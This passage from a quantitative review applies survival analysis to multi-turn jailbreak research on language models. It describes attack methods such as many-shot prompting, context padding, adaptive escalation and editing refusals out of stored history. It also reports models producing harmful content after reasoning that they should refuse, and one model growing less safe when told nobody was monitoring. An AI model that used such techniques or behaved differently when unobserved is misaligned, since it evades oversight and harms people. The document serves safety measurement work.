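The paper also reports that models trained on single prompts do much worse in conversations. With one such method, TIS, the smaller model passed 73.2% of single-prompt tests but only 26.9% of multi-turn ones. The researchers see this as a failure to transfer safe behavior to longer conversations, but one would expect a large drop even if the history had no effect on the model. The conversations average 6.3 turns, and a model that passed each turn independently 73.2% of the time would pass them all only about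 14% of the time. This is a rough benchmark because the two tests use different prompts and pass marks.

### Comparing the five studies

The last column gives the direction of the hazard in the study's own unit of time.

| Study | Event | Unit | Limit | Failures | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Helpful to a Fault* | Agent completes every phase of a harmful plan | Strategy of up to 10 turns | 10 strategies | 78 of 176 for GPT-5.1 and 150 of 176 for Qwen3-Next, in English | Probably falls per strategy; cannot be read per turn |
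| *Time-To-Inconsistency* | First wrong answer after a correct one | Round of questioning | 8 rounds | 88 of 140 in the sample with timing | Rises in that sample |
| *SAGE* | At least one harmful reply | Turn | 5, 6 or 7 turns | About 430 of 6,300 | Cannot be read; the overall rates fit a flat hazard |
| Asif and colleagues | Agent takes a prohibited action | Turn | 1, 4 or 8 turns, or full length (14.7 on average) | More than 500, of which 16 have published timing | Cannot be read |
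| *SaFeR-Steer* | First reply with a safety score below 2 | Turn | 10 turns | More than half of conversations on some test sets before training | Lower after training; shape unclear |

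## Can the hazard fall although no reply becomes safer?

The hazard can fall from turn to turn even if the chance of failure never changes within any conversation. Attacks tend to succeed first on the easiest requests, so the conversations that remain have harder ones. This probably happened in the STING tests of AI agents. A falling hazard is therefore not enough to show that the model is growing more resistant to the attacker.

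Let p be the failure probability per turn for one request, the same at every turn. A conversation about that request survives t turns with probability (1 − p)^t, which is an exponential. If requests differ, pooled survival is the average of their separate curves:

S(t) = average of (1 − p)^t over all requests

This average is exponential only if every request has the same p. Suppose that 10% of requests are easy, with p = 0.5, and the other 90% are hard, with p = 0.002. Then

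S(t) = 0.1 × 0.5^t + 0.9 × 0.998^t

| Turn | Easy requests among conversations still at risk | Pooled hazard | Cumulative failure | Cumulative failure if the hazard stayed at 5.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5.2% | 5.2% | 5.2% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 2.8% | 7.9% | 10.1% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 1.6% | 9.3% | 14.7% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 0.5% | 10.6% | 23.4% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 0.2% | 11.8% | 41.3% |

The pooled hazard falls to about a twenty-fifth of its starting value, although no request becomes safer. By turn 10, almost all the conversations with easy requests have already failed, so the pooled hazard is that of the hard ones. The curve also fails the doubling test, because 89% of conversations survive five turns and 88% survive ten, whereas exponential decay would leave 80% after ten.

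The size of each drop depends on how much the remaining requests differ. If v(t) is the variance of p among the conversations at risk at turn t, then

h(t + 1) = h(t) − v(t) / (1 − h(t))

A variance can't be negative, so when every p is constant, the pooled hazard can fall or stay level but never rise. A rising hazard is therefore more informative than a falling one. In Jamil and Schmitt's medical conversations, the hazard roughly doubled between turns 1 and 2, which no mixture of models and scenarios with constant hazards could produce. Selection alone could explain the falling hazard in Owiredu-Ashley's pilot and the apparent protective effect of accumulated drift in *Time-To-Inconsistency*.

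### Two shortcuts that miss in opposite directions

A tester who measured only the first turn of the example would find a 5.2% failure rate. Compounding that rate over ten turns predicts that 41% of conversations will fail, but only 12% do. The prediction is too high because the first-turn rate comes almost entirely from the easy requests, which can each add only one failure per conversation. Compounding applies the same rate in later turns to the hard requests, which rarely lead to failures.

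Jensen's inequality shows that the error always goes this way when each p is constant. For a function whose graph curves upwards, the average of the function's values is at least as large as its value at the average. The graph of (1 − p)^t, plotted against p, curves upwards for any t above 1, because its second derivative, t(t − 1)(1 − p)^(t − 2), is never negative. Therefore

average of (1 − p)^t ≥ (1 − average p)^t

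The left side is the true pooled survival, and the right side is the shortcut's prediction. After the first turn, they are equal only if all requests have the same p.

If the hazard rises within conversations, as in Jamil and Schmitt's test, the shortcut can err the other way.

One could instead estimate a separate rate for each request, compound each one and then average the results. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, tested this on 159 harmful requests, using 100 independent tries per request to predict how many would produce at least one failure in 1,000 tries. The predictions were too low, because 100 tries are too few to measure small rates. A request with a true rate of 0.5% has a 61% chance of producing no failures in 100 tries. The method then estimates its rate as zero, although the request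 has a 99% chance of producing at least one failure in 1,000 tries.

Across 12 combinations of attack, target and judge, this method missed the measured result by 12 percentage points on average. Feng and colleagues reduced the error to 1.7 points by assuming that the rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. (*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) fits the same distribution to repeated attempts at solving problems.)

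### When failure probabilities follow a beta distribution

A beta distribution has two positive parameters, a and b, and its mean is a/(a + b). If p follows this distribution across requests, the mean is the pooled hazard at turn 1. Every safe turn shifts the mix of surviving conversations towards lower values of p. By Bayes' rule, the surviving values still follow a beta distribution after t − 1 safe turns, but b has grown by t − 1. The hazard at turn t is the mean of this new distribution:

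h(t) = a / (a + b + t − 1)

For survival, Feng and colleagues derive the exact formula

S(t) = [Γ(a + b) / Γ(b)] × [Γ(b + t) / Γ(a + b + t)]

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. For large t, this is close to a constant times t^(−a), which is a power law. Under a power law, doubling the number of turns always multiplies survival by the same factor, here 2^(−a). Under an exponential, each additional turn does so.

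With a = 0.4 and b = 4, values that Feng and colleagues use in a simulation, the hazard is 9.1% at turn 1, 3.0% at turn 10 and 0.4% at turn 100. Survival is 59% after ten turns and 26% after 100. If the hazard stayed at 9.1%, these figures would be 39% and less than 0.01%. Survival also has no fixed half-life. Half of the conversations fail by turn 18, and half of the rest fail by about turn 115.

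### The same prompt, ten times

*Quantifying LLM Safety Degradation Under Repeated Attacks Using Survival Analysis* (Topol, 2026) measured this kind of curve by sending 60 harmful prompts to three small open models, repeating each prompt word for word up to ten times and stopping at the first unsafe reply. The prompts came in equal numbers from three categories of HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, judged a reply unsafe if it gave specific, usable steps, even if it refused the overall goal.

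For Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini, 26 of the 60 prompts failed in the first five tries, so survival was 0.57. Five of the remaining 34 failed in the next five tries, which lowered survival to 0.48. A constant hazard would have led to about 15 failures in those next five tries and survival of 0.32. The difference between the two failure rates, 43% and 15%, is about 2.8 standard errors if the prompts are independent, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

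Each try in Topol's protocol probably began with an empty history, because the protocol starts with a fresh conversation and ends with an instruction to repeat up to ten times, and Topol describes the attacks as single-turn. However, Topol doesn't state outright that the conversation was reset before every retry. If it was, the model received the same input each time, so each prompt had a constant failure probability and the falling hazard must come from differences between prompts. If the history carried over, the earlier refusals could also have made the model more likely to refuse again.

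Topol interprets the result differently, calling the first six tries "a critical window where safety guardrails weaken" and suggesting context resets as a defense. If each try started a fresh conversation, there would be no history to reset, and the guardrails would be equally weak on every try. Fewer prompts fail later because the easiest ones have already failed.

The three categories differ greatly, which accounts for part of the fall.

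| Phi-3 Mini, 20 prompts per category | Survival after 5 tries | After 10 tries, constant hazard | After 10 tries, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| General harm | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Illegal activities | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| All prompts | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.48 |

If each category had its own constant hazard, overall survival after ten tries would be the average of 0.06, 0.42 and 0.64, or about 0.375. Differences between categories therefore explain about a third of the gap between 0.32 and 0.48. The rest would have to come from differences between prompts in the same category. This split is imprecise because each category has 20 prompts. Some of these differences may also come from the judge, which disagreed with human labels in 17% of test cases and may raise more false alarms on certain prompts.

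The other two models failed too rarely to show much about the shape of the hazard. Meta's Llama 3.2 3B failed on six prompts, five of them in the first five tries, and Alibaba's Qwen3 4B failed on four, two in each half. Topol calls both hazards largely constant, but a falling hazard could easily produce the same results.

The reported median times to failure can also be misleading. The median is two tries for both Phi-3 Mini and Llama 3.2, although 90% of prompts had still not broken Llama 3.2 after ten. These medians evidently cover only the prompts that broke the model, which hides most of the difference between the two models.

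### Power laws, and a floor under the hazard

Longer series of attempts show the same effect. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, reanalyzed attacks on several models that used many random variations of 159 HarmBench prompts. For each prompt, survival fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as expected for independent attempts, but survival averaged over all prompts fell roughly as a power law for most models.

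A prompt usually survives k attempts only if its failure probability p on each attempt is below about 1/k. Average survival after many attempts therefore depends on how many prompts have p very close to zero. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that average survival falls as k^(−b) when the density of p near zero is proportional to p^(b − 1), and that the converse holds under mild conditions. The beta distribution is one example, with b equal to its parameter a.

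Llama 3 8B was an exception, and its average survival fell faster than any power law. Every prompt broke the model within the allowed number of attempts, so the test set had no prompts with a near-zero success rate to keep the average up.

What if even the hardest request has some minimum chance of failure? Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, work partly funded by Harvard's Kempner Institute, derive a formula that covers both cases. If the lowest failure probability in the pool is p_min, and μ = −ln(1 − p_min), then for large k, survival is approximately

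S(k) ≈ C × k^(−ν) × e^(−μk)

Here, ν depends on how rare the hardest requests are, and C is a constant. If p_min is zero, μ is also zero and only the power law remains. Otherwise, the exponential factor eventually dominates, because the pooled hazard stops falling when it reaches p_min.

Halder and colleagues call the change from one pattern to the other a polynomial-exponential crossover, and they found signs of it in experiments. Without an attack, Llama 3.2 3B almost always replied safely to many prompts, and μ was close to zero. When they added a string of text designed to weaken refusals, the highest probability of a safe reply fell to about 0.9, so even the safest prompt would draw an unsafe reply on about one try in ten, and the pooled hazard would level off at about that rate. A stronger GPT model stayed close to a power law under attack.

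In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) argues that the exponential part may come from the size of the test set. Any finite set of prompts has a hardest one, and once all the others have failed, survival is that prompt's own exponential curve divided by the number of prompts. With 400 prompts and up to 10,000 attempts, the exponential part began after about 100 attempts for Qwen2.5 3B. It began earlier in smaller random subsets of the prompts, as expected if the hardest prompt in each set were responsible. With a stricter judge, it didn't begin within 10,000 attempts. Biroli also found no fixed power law, since the exponent rose from 0.1 after two attempts to more than 2 after several hundred.

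Biroli's main experiments added random noise to the model's input instead of using Halder and colleagues' strings, so they don't rule out a real floor for attacks that use those strings. They do mean that a straight line at the end of a plot of log survival may describe a single prompt. The exact failure rates are unreliable, since people who checked a sample of replies agreed with only 14% of the main judge's unsafe labels.

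All these experiments use independent tries rather than a growing conversation. They show that differences between requests are enough to make the hazard fall, but they can't show how much of the fall in a real conversation comes from these differences.

### When selection hides a real rise

Selection can also hide a decline in safety. Suppose that in the example of easy and hard requests, the hazard of the hard ones grows by a tenth at every turn, from 0.2% at turn 1 to 0.47% at turn 10. The pooled hazard still falls from 5.2% to 0.5%, although the hazard of nine in ten requests has more than doubled. The pooled hazard rises only after turn 8, by 0.05 percentage points, and few experiments are large enough to detect such a small increase.

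In the same way, a pooled curve can look perfectly exponential even if the hazard isn't constant within conversations. If requests differ in difficulty, selection lowers the pooled hazard at every turn, so the pooled hazard can stay level only if the hazard rises in at least some conversations.

Suppose each request has a constant probability of failure at every reply, and these probabilities follow a Beta(a, b) distribution across requests. The pooled hazard at reply t is then a/(a + b + t − 1). A set of identical requests for which the model becomes safer at that rate has the same hazard and the same survival curve, so more conversations of the same kind can't distinguish the two cases if the analyst looks only at the pooled curve.

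The experimenter can separate the two explanations by holding many conversations about each request. Suppose there are 100 conversations on each of ten requests, one easy and nine hard, with the original constant probabilities. On average, 50 conversations about the easy request fail at turn 1, and 25 of the other 50 fail at turn 2, so the hazard is 50% both times. About two of the 900 conversations about hard requests fail at each turn, a hazard of 0.2%. The pooled hazard drops from 5.2% to 2.8%, although the hazard for each request stays the same. If the hazard also fell within single requests, differences between requests could not fully explain the drop.

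Two failures per turn among nine requests are too few to estimate a hazard for each one. A random-effects model combines the information by adding one term to the logistic regression for hazards:

ln[h_ij(t) / (1 − h_ij(t))] = α_t + u_i

Here, i is the request, j is the conversation, and α_t is the turn effect as before, shared by all requests. The new term, u_i, which survival analysts call a frailty, measures how easy request i is to break and is the same in all of that request's conversations. We treat the u_i as draws from a common distribution, usually normal with mean zero, and estimate its spread rather than estimating each u_i freely.

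If the pooled hazard falls only because of selection between requests, the spread of u_i will be large and α_t will be roughly flat. If conversations become more dangerous as they continue, α_t will rise. Without u_i in the model, α_t will also include the effect of selection, so it will fall even if nothing changes within conversations.

Feng and colleagues' beta fit is a simpler model of this kind, with a random effect for each request but no effect of time. Biroli's fit also combines all prompts, including those that never failed, whose failure probability is known only to be low. Fitting prompts separately meant dropping the ones that rarely or never failed, and Llama 3.1 8B's typical failure probability per try was then estimated at about 13%, compared with 6% in the combined fit.

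The random-effects model needs several conversations per request. With only one, the experimenter can't separate α_t from the spread of u_i, and the estimates depend on the distribution assumed for u_i. The model also assumes the turn has the same effect on every request. If some attacks escalate early and others late, the experimenter has to estimate separate turn effects for each type of attack.

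Conversations about the same request can also differ. An attacker may happen to choose a convincing story in one conversation and a weak one in the next, so the conversations with weaker stories stay safe longer. A random effect for each request doesn't remove this kind of selection. Salmani and Lewis held 2,500 long conversations for each combination of model and request, and the share of safe replies fell more slowly after the sixth reply. Each of their curves covers a single request, so the slowdown can't come from differences between requests, but it could come from differences between conversations.

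## Is length itself the cause, or what happens during the conversation?

By turn 20 of an attack, a conversation differs from turn 1 in at least five ways. The context, meaning all the text the model processes before it replies, is much longer. The attacker has made more attempts, and the requests have usually become more explicit. The attacker has also read 19 replies and knows which approaches led to a refusal. The history now contains the model's earlier replies, including any refusals and concessions. All of these grow with the turn number, so a curve plotted against turns can't separate their effects.

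More attempts raise the cumulative chance of failure without changing the hazard. An attacker who escalates or learns more about the target can raise the hazard even if the target's resistance stays the same. Only a longer context and the target's own earlier replies can make the target less safe on the same message. Escalation is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since Salmani and Lewis found that replies worsened while the attacker's messages grew milder.

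### More text

In 2024, Anthropic researchers described an attack called many-shot jailbreaking. The attacker writes one long prompt full of invented exchanges, in which an assistant answers harmful questions, and puts the real request at the end. The attack takes a single turn, but the text resembles a long conversation in which the model has repeatedly complied. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reported that the attack's effectiveness followed a power law as the context grew. This suggested that a history of compliance makes further compliance more likely.

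But adding examples also makes a prompt longer, so Kim, Lee and colleagues tested the two effects separately. They prepared sets of 128, 512 and 2,048 harmful examples that all filled the same 128,000 tokens, and they tested open Llama and Qwen models on 50 harmful requests. The attack's success depended mainly on the length of the context and much less on the number of examples. On the Llama models, harmless questions and answers worked at least as well as harmful ones, and meaningless text worked too. As the context grew, the success rate typically rose, fell and then rose again near the maximum length.

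These results don't show that length alone defeats the safeguards. Most of the tests began with an instruction designed to weaken refusals. With an ordinary instruction, the attacks mostly failed until the context was nearly full. Safety training may explain why harmful examples worked no better than harmless ones. Meta reported training Llama 3.1 against many-shot attacks, and in a version of Llama 3.1 8B without instruction training, harmful examples did work better.

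A more direct test of length is to add irrelevant text to an otherwise unchanged request. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar et al., 2025) gave AI agents the same tasks with up to 200,000 tokens of padding. With random padding placed after the task, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate on harmful tasks rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80% to about 10% according to the paper's abstract, but only by half according to its results section. GPT-5 refused most harmful tasks at every length tested. Adding text therefore changed refusal rates in some models, but not in a consistent direction.

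Padding also made some agents worse at harmless tasks. GPT-4.1-nano's score on these tasks fell from 80% to 40%, and Grok 4 Fast's fell to zero. Some of the extra refusals may therefore have had little to do with safety. Hadeliya and colleagues make the same point and question whether refusal rate is a good measure of an agent's safety.

Most conversations are also much shorter than 200,000 tokens. If a turn averages 500 tokens, a 51-turn conversation has about 25,000. But Grok 4 Fast's refusals began to decline after 5,000 tokens, which such a conversation would reach by turn 10.

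### More attempts

*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a larger budget helps the attacker by running five multi-turn attacks on 159 harmful requests under two sets of limits. The generous setting followed each attack's original design and allowed up to 50 interactions with the target. The strict setting allowed up to ten, with at most three retries per turn and no restarts. The last column below extends the ten-interaction result to 50, assuming that every interaction carries the same risk.

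| Success rate against GPT-5 | Up to 10 interactions | Up to 50 interactions | Predicted for 50 at constant risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 24.8% | 24.1% | 76% |
| CoA | 45.9% | 81.1% | 95% |
| ActorBreaker | 15.1% | 35.2% | 56% |
| FITD | 65.4% | 71.1% | 99% |
| XTeaming | 31.8% | 56.6% | 85% |

Three of the attacks gained 20 points or more from the larger budget. None gained as much as constant risk would predict, so the increases are not evidence that later interactions are more dangerous. The prediction is rough, because an attack may stop well before reaching its limit. Each attack also used its own judge. When Zhang and colleagues required three judges to agree, FITD's success rate against GPT-5 in the generous setting dropped from 71.1% to 12.0%.

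An attack with 50 interactions can happen without a long conversation, because a retry rewrites the latest message and a restart goes back to an earlier turn or to the beginning. The two settings differ in turns, retries and restarts, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of ten extra turns. The number of turns can also overstate the number of attempts, as in *ADVERSA*, where the attacker sometimes refused to write a message.

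Some differences between attacks may come from what the attacker learns. With equal limits and all three judges in agreement, Crescendo and XTeaming did best against all four targets. Both write each message after reading the target's replies, while the other three plan their messages in advance. The attacks differ in other ways too, but the result fits Asif and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o failed half as often when the simulated user couldn't see its replies.

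#### Scripts selected because they worked

*MultiBreak* (Song, Liu et al., 2026) reports that attacks succeed more often as the number of turns increases. Its benchmark contains 10,389 scripted attacks of two to six turns. The paper describes the scripts as grouped by "the number of turns required for a successful jailbreak", but its procedure doesn't establish how many turns a request requires.

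For most of the benchmark, a model wrote a script for each harmful request, with a length drawn at random between two and six turns. If the script jailbroke enough of the test models, the researchers added it to the benchmark and removed the request from the pool. They rewrote some of the other scripts and discarded the rest. A request with a successful six-turn script might have needed only two turns, because the researchers didn't try a shorter script once the longer one had worked.

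This selection can also hide a real effect of length. Suppose half of all requests are easy and half are hard, two-turn scripts work only on the easy ones, and six-turn scripts work on both, so the true success rates are 50% and 100%. After the failures are discarded, both groups contain only scripts that worked, and the two-turn group covers only easy requests. Measuring the effect of length requires the success rate of all the scripts written at each length, including the discarded ones.

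The comparison with single-turn prompts has the opposite problem. A different generator wrote those prompts, apparently without the same selection for success, so the multi-turn scripts had an advantage unrelated to the number of turns. Song and colleagues report that six turns raised success by up to 44.8% in the five categories with the lowest single-turn rates. But categories chosen for low scores would probably score higher on any second test, because some scored low by chance.

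In the same benchmark, replaying each script made it more likely to succeed at least once, though the conversations didn't get any longer. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the scripts succeeded against DeepSeek-R1-7B 26.6% of the time on a single trial, 66.5% within five trials and 77.9% within ten.

### What the history contains

The strongest evidence that conversation history matters comes from STAR, a testing framework that Li, Zhang and colleagues presented in *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* (2026) at the machine-learning conference ICML. They treat the history as a state that determines how the target model handles the next message. Another model writes the attacker's messages for up to seven turns and adapts them to the target's replies. An attack succeeds if the judge, GPT-4o, gives a reply the worst of five scores.

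Llama 3 8B failed on 94% of 100 harmful requests. When Li, Zhang and colleagues removed the history, so that every message started a fresh conversation, the failure rate dropped by 25.5%, more than after any other change they made. The paper doesn't specify whether the drop is in percentage points or relative to the original rate, but either way the model still failed on about 70% of the requests.

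Most of the requests that jailbroke the model with a history would therefore have done so without one. History still has a large effect, which the gap between the two success rates understates because rates near 100% have little room to rise. A constant hazard over seven turns would have to be about 33% per turn to reach the 94% seen with history, compared with 16% to reach the 70% seen without it. This conversion ignores STAR's retries, so the true hazards per attempt are lower.

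Another experiment produced three results that length alone can't explain. The researchers edited the conversation history but kept the final request the same. Shuffling the parts of the history reduced compliance, although the text was just as long. Inserting a refusal also reduced it, although this made the text longer. Keeping only the last part led to more compliance than keeping the last two.

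However, STAR had built the histories step by step to suit the target, so almost any change might have made them less effective. A useful control would be a neutral edit, such as paraphrasing one reply or inserting a harmless sentence as long as the refusal. If compliance fell as much after a neutral edit, the refusals would have no special effect.

Li, Zhang and colleagues also looked inside Llama 3 8B for the refusal direction, a pattern of internal activity that accompanies refusals. Their measure of this pattern fell from 2.35 for the original harmful request to 0.13 after the first turn of the attack, then to 0.08 and −0.008 over the next two. They describe a steady drift away from the refusal direction, but about 94% of the decline had happened by the end of the first turn, before the conversation had become long. How the attacker framed the request at the start seems to have mattered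 much more than the accumulation of turns.

#### Concessions that repeat

Kasu, Lukas and Poppi (2026) report in *When the Chain of Thought Knows Better* that a model can adopt an unsafe position early and repeat it for the rest of the conversation. They held 450 conversations of 15 turns with three small reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before each reply. Judges labeled the reasoning safe but the reply unsafe in up to 13.8% of Qwen-4B-Thinking's turns, depending on its instructions. In some cases, the model wrote in its reasoning that it should refuse, then gave the harmful content anyway.

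This could happen because the model copies its earlier replies, but there are other explanations. Small models often repeat themselves, and an attacker who was persuasive at turn 3 may still be persuasive at turn 10. Kasu and colleagues don't report how many conversations became stuck in this way, and they didn't edit the histories to test whether an earlier unsafe reply caused the later ones.

The results also show that the number of turns doesn't determine the trend. Qwen-4B-Thinking's replies became less safe over 15 turns when its instructions implied that nobody was monitoring the conversation. DeepSeek-R1-7B mostly stayed safe throughout under different instructions that also promised privacy. The attacker model and the number of turns were the same in both cases.

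Even if unsafe replies cause more unsafe replies, this can't change the survival curve, which depends only on first failures. Only refusals and milder concessions that the judge still labels safe can affect the hazard.

#### Refusals that harden

If refusals make later refusals more likely, the hazard will fall as a conversation continues, even for a single request. This would be a real gain in safety, unlike the selection effect in which only the hard requests remain. STAR replaces refusals in the stored history with harmless text, on the assumption that they have this effect. When the researchers disabled STAR's retries after setbacks, refusals stayed in the history and the failure rate dropped by 19.7%. But the attacker also had fewer attempts, which would have lowered the rate even if the refusals had no influence.

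A hazard measured with STAR therefore wouldn't apply directly to an ordinary chat, where the target's earlier refusals stay in the conversation history. If those refusals do make later ones more likely, survival in an ordinary chat should level off more than it would under STAR.

### Does drift level off?

Changes in a model's behavior may also stop growing after a few turns. *Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) measured how far models drift from a user's original goal. Its measure, D(t), is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the tested model's word probabilities and GPT-4.1's at turn t, given the same history. It is zero when the two models make identical predictions.

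In one task, the models had to keep to a fixed format for eight turns while the user increasingly asked them to break it. In another, they played customers with a goal, such as changing a flight. D(t) fluctuated but didn't keep growing. The researchers then fitted the change from one turn to the next:

D(t + 1) − D(t) = a + b × D(t)

If b is negative, a large divergence tends to shrink, and D(t) settles around −a/b. This equilibrium was 20.4 for Llama 3.1 8B, and reminding the model of the goal lowered it to 17.6.

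The fit is weak evidence of a force that pulls the model back. Over only about eight turns, random fluctuations can produce a negative b even if nothing limits the drift in the long run. Dongre and colleagues also distinguish between this kind of drift and a departure from the model's intended values, and they didn't measure refusals.

If safety behaved in the same way, the hazard would change over the first few turns and then settle at a constant value, provided that the attacker kept up the same pressure. From then on, survival would decay exponentially. Survival could therefore keep falling towards zero even after the model's state had levelled off.

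### Experiments that would isolate length

#### The same request after neutral conversations

An experimenter could write harmless conversations of 0, 10 and 50 turns and end each with the same harmful request, with no repeated attempts, escalation or earlier concessions. If the share of unsafe replies rose with the number of turns, length itself would be responsible. If it stayed flat, the decline in real attacks would have to come from the other causes. Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% with 80% probability would take about 430 independent conversations at each length.

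The padding experiments of Hadeliya and colleagues come close to testing the effect of harmless turns before a single request, but they add text without adding turns. *ALTSTEER* used a single harmless exchange and measured internal activity. Liu and colleagues inserted harmless turns, but before an escalating attack. In a test with a single request, the judge should label only the reply to that request, to avoid false alarms on the harmless turns.

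#### The same attempts in fresh conversations

An experimenter could separate the effect of repeated attempts from the effect of conversation history by sending each of the 20 messages in an attack in a new conversation. If the cumulative failure rate were the same as in the continuous conversation, the number of attempts would explain the whole rise. A higher rate in the continuous conversation would show that history makes the target less safe, and a lower rate would suggest that earlier refusals make later ones more likely.

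STAR's test without history found effects of both attempts and history. But its attacker adapted to the replies, so the messages probably differed between the two conditions. A cleaner test would use identical messages in both conditions, each written to make sense without the earlier ones.

#### A fixed script with the replies replaced

An experimenter can keep the user's messages the same and replace each of the target model's earlier concessions with a refusal of equal length. If the final reply becomes safer, the concessions were part of the cause. If nothing changes, the user's messages or the length of the text must be responsible. Replacing earlier refusals with neutral replies would test whether refusing makes the model more likely to refuse again.

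Li, Zhang and colleagues come close to separating the effect of length from the effect of what happens in the conversation. They insert refusals into the history or replace its first part with a refusal, but these edits also change its length. A better experiment would keep the length fixed and use neutral replacements as a control. It should also include histories from attacks that failed, because if a history already led to an unsafe reply, an edit has more room to make the reply safer than to make it worse.

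#### Equal text, different numbers of turns

Finally, the experimenter could divide the same 10,000 tokens into five long turns or 50 short ones before making the same request. If the target were less safe after 50 turns, the repeated switching between user and model would itself affect safety. If it were equally safe after both, the amount of text or its content would better explain any decline in safety.

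The many-shot tests that packed different numbers of examples into the same length are similar. Length mattered more than the number of examples in those tests, but all of the exchanges were inside one prompt. *M2S* (2025) rewrites whole multi-turn attacks as single prompts and presents this as a way to combine the effectiveness of long attacks with the efficiency of short ones. If the rewritten prompts worked as well as the original conversations, the attacks wouldn't depend on having many turns. If they worked less well, either the missing turns or the new wording could be the reason, so the experiment would have to keep the wording the same.

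## How can exponential decay be told apart from other curves?

Even a well-controlled experiment covers a limited number of turns, and several curves will usually fit its data. Curves that nearly coincide over those turns can diverge widely for longer conversations.

### The other candidates

The Weibull curve adds one parameter to the exponential:

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^k)

The scale λ is the turn by which 63% of conversations have failed, and the shape k sets the direction of the hazard, which the appendix of *Time-To-Inconsistency* gives as

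h(t) = (k/λ) × (t/λ)^(k − 1)

If k is 1, the hazard doesn't depend on t and the curve is exponential. If k is below 1, the hazard falls over time, possibly just because requests differ in difficulty. If k is above 1, it rises. (These formulas treat time as continuous. In whole turns, the hazard is 1 − S(t)/S(t − 1).)

The log-logistic curve also has a scale and a shape:

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/λ)^k)

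Here λ is the turn by which half of conversations have failed. The log-logistic hazard is the Weibull hazard divided by 1 + (t/λ)^k. It always falls if k is 1 or less, but rises to a peak and then falls if k is above 1. In Jamil and Schmitt's medical conversations, the pooled hazard doubled at turn 2 and then dropped below its starting value. A Weibull hazard can't match this pattern because it can't change direction. Salmani and Lewis found a similar pattern in the share of safe replies, which began to fall at around depth 3 or 4, near the model's second reply, and declined more gradually later. In very long conversations, log-logistic survival falls as t^(−k), the same kind of power law that a mix of easy and hard requests can produce.

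If some conversations never fail, survival levels off above zero. Medical statisticians call these curves cure models, and *A Bayesian Approach to Causal Cure Models* (2026) traces them to work by Boag in 1949 and by Berkson and Gage in 1952. The formula is

S(t) = c + (1 − c) × S₀(t)

where c is the share that never fails and S₀ is survival among the rest. The earlier example in which the model never answers 20 of 100 requests has this form, with c = 0.2, and its pooled hazard shrinks towards zero.

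The usual sign of an immune group is a long, stable plateau in the survival curve, together with outside evidence that some cases are immune. The plateau alone isn't enough. Suppose 80 conversations continue from turn 11 to turn 50 without a failure. By the rule of three, those 3,200 safe turns are still consistent with a hazard of about 0.1% per turn. At that rate, around 60% of the conversations would fail over the next 1,000 turns. *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* (2026) also warns against using cure models to classify individual cases, because nobody can directly observe which ones are immune.

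Finally, the hazard may jump at some threshold. If it is h₁ through turn m and h₂ afterwards, then for later turns

S(t) = (1 − h₁)^m × (1 − h₂)^(t − m)

This is the simplest version of a piecewise exponential, which divides time into intervals and gives each its own constant hazard. *Bayesian Semiparametric Mixture Cure (Frailty) Models* (2025) uses this approach to estimate the hazard's shape from the data, and with one interval the curve is an ordinary exponential. The "phase transition" that Cao and colleagues describe would correspond to a jump in the hazard after the third or fourth turn, although their safety scores aren't hazards.

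### Why short tests cannot decide

Suppose 20% of conversations fail within ten turns. The table shows cumulative failure for four curves that match this result. In the last one, 80% of conversations never fail and the rest have a 50% chance of failing at each turn.

| Cumulative failure | Turn 1 | Turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 20 | Turn 50 | Turn 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 2.2% | 10.6% | 20% | 36% | 67% | 89% |
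| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 5.5% | 13.7% | 20% | 29% | 44% | 59% |
| Log-logistic, k = 0.6 | 5.9% | 14.2% | 20% | 27% | 40% | 50% |
| Never-fail group | 10% | 19.4% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The ten-turn failure rate is therefore compatible with anything from 20% to 89% by turn 100, even among these four.

The timing of failures gives limited help in telling the curves apart. In 100 conversations, the exponential predicts about two failures at turn 1 and the Weibull about five, but the exponential's constant hazard would still produce five or more about 7% of the time. The Weibull and log-logistic curves differ by at most 0.6 percentage points in the first ten turns, and detecting a gap that small at any single turn would take roughly 20,000 conversations. By turn 100, they differ by nine points.

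Longer conversations are more useful for telling the curves apart than additional short ones. At turn 20, the exponential is already seven percentage points above the Weibull, which is about three standard errors with 400 conversations.

A threshold curve can be even harder to detect. Suppose the hazard is 2.2% through turn 10 and then jumps to 10%. The curve matches the exponential in the table for the first ten turns, so no number of ten-turn conversations could reveal the jump. But 72% of conversations would fail by turn 20, and almost all by turn 100.

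Real safety data are just as ambiguous. In Liu and colleagues' escalating attack on LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, 55% of five-turn trials and 22% of 20-turn trials had no unsafe reply. A Weibull curve through these two values (k = 0.67) predicts 39% at ten turns and 29% at 15, while a log-logistic curve (k = 1.06) predicts 37% and 28%. The measured values were 38% and 28%, so both curves are accurate to within about one percentage point. At 100 turns, however, the Weibull curve predicts that about 1% of conversations would remain safe, and the log-logistic curve about 5%.

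### The half-life of AI agents

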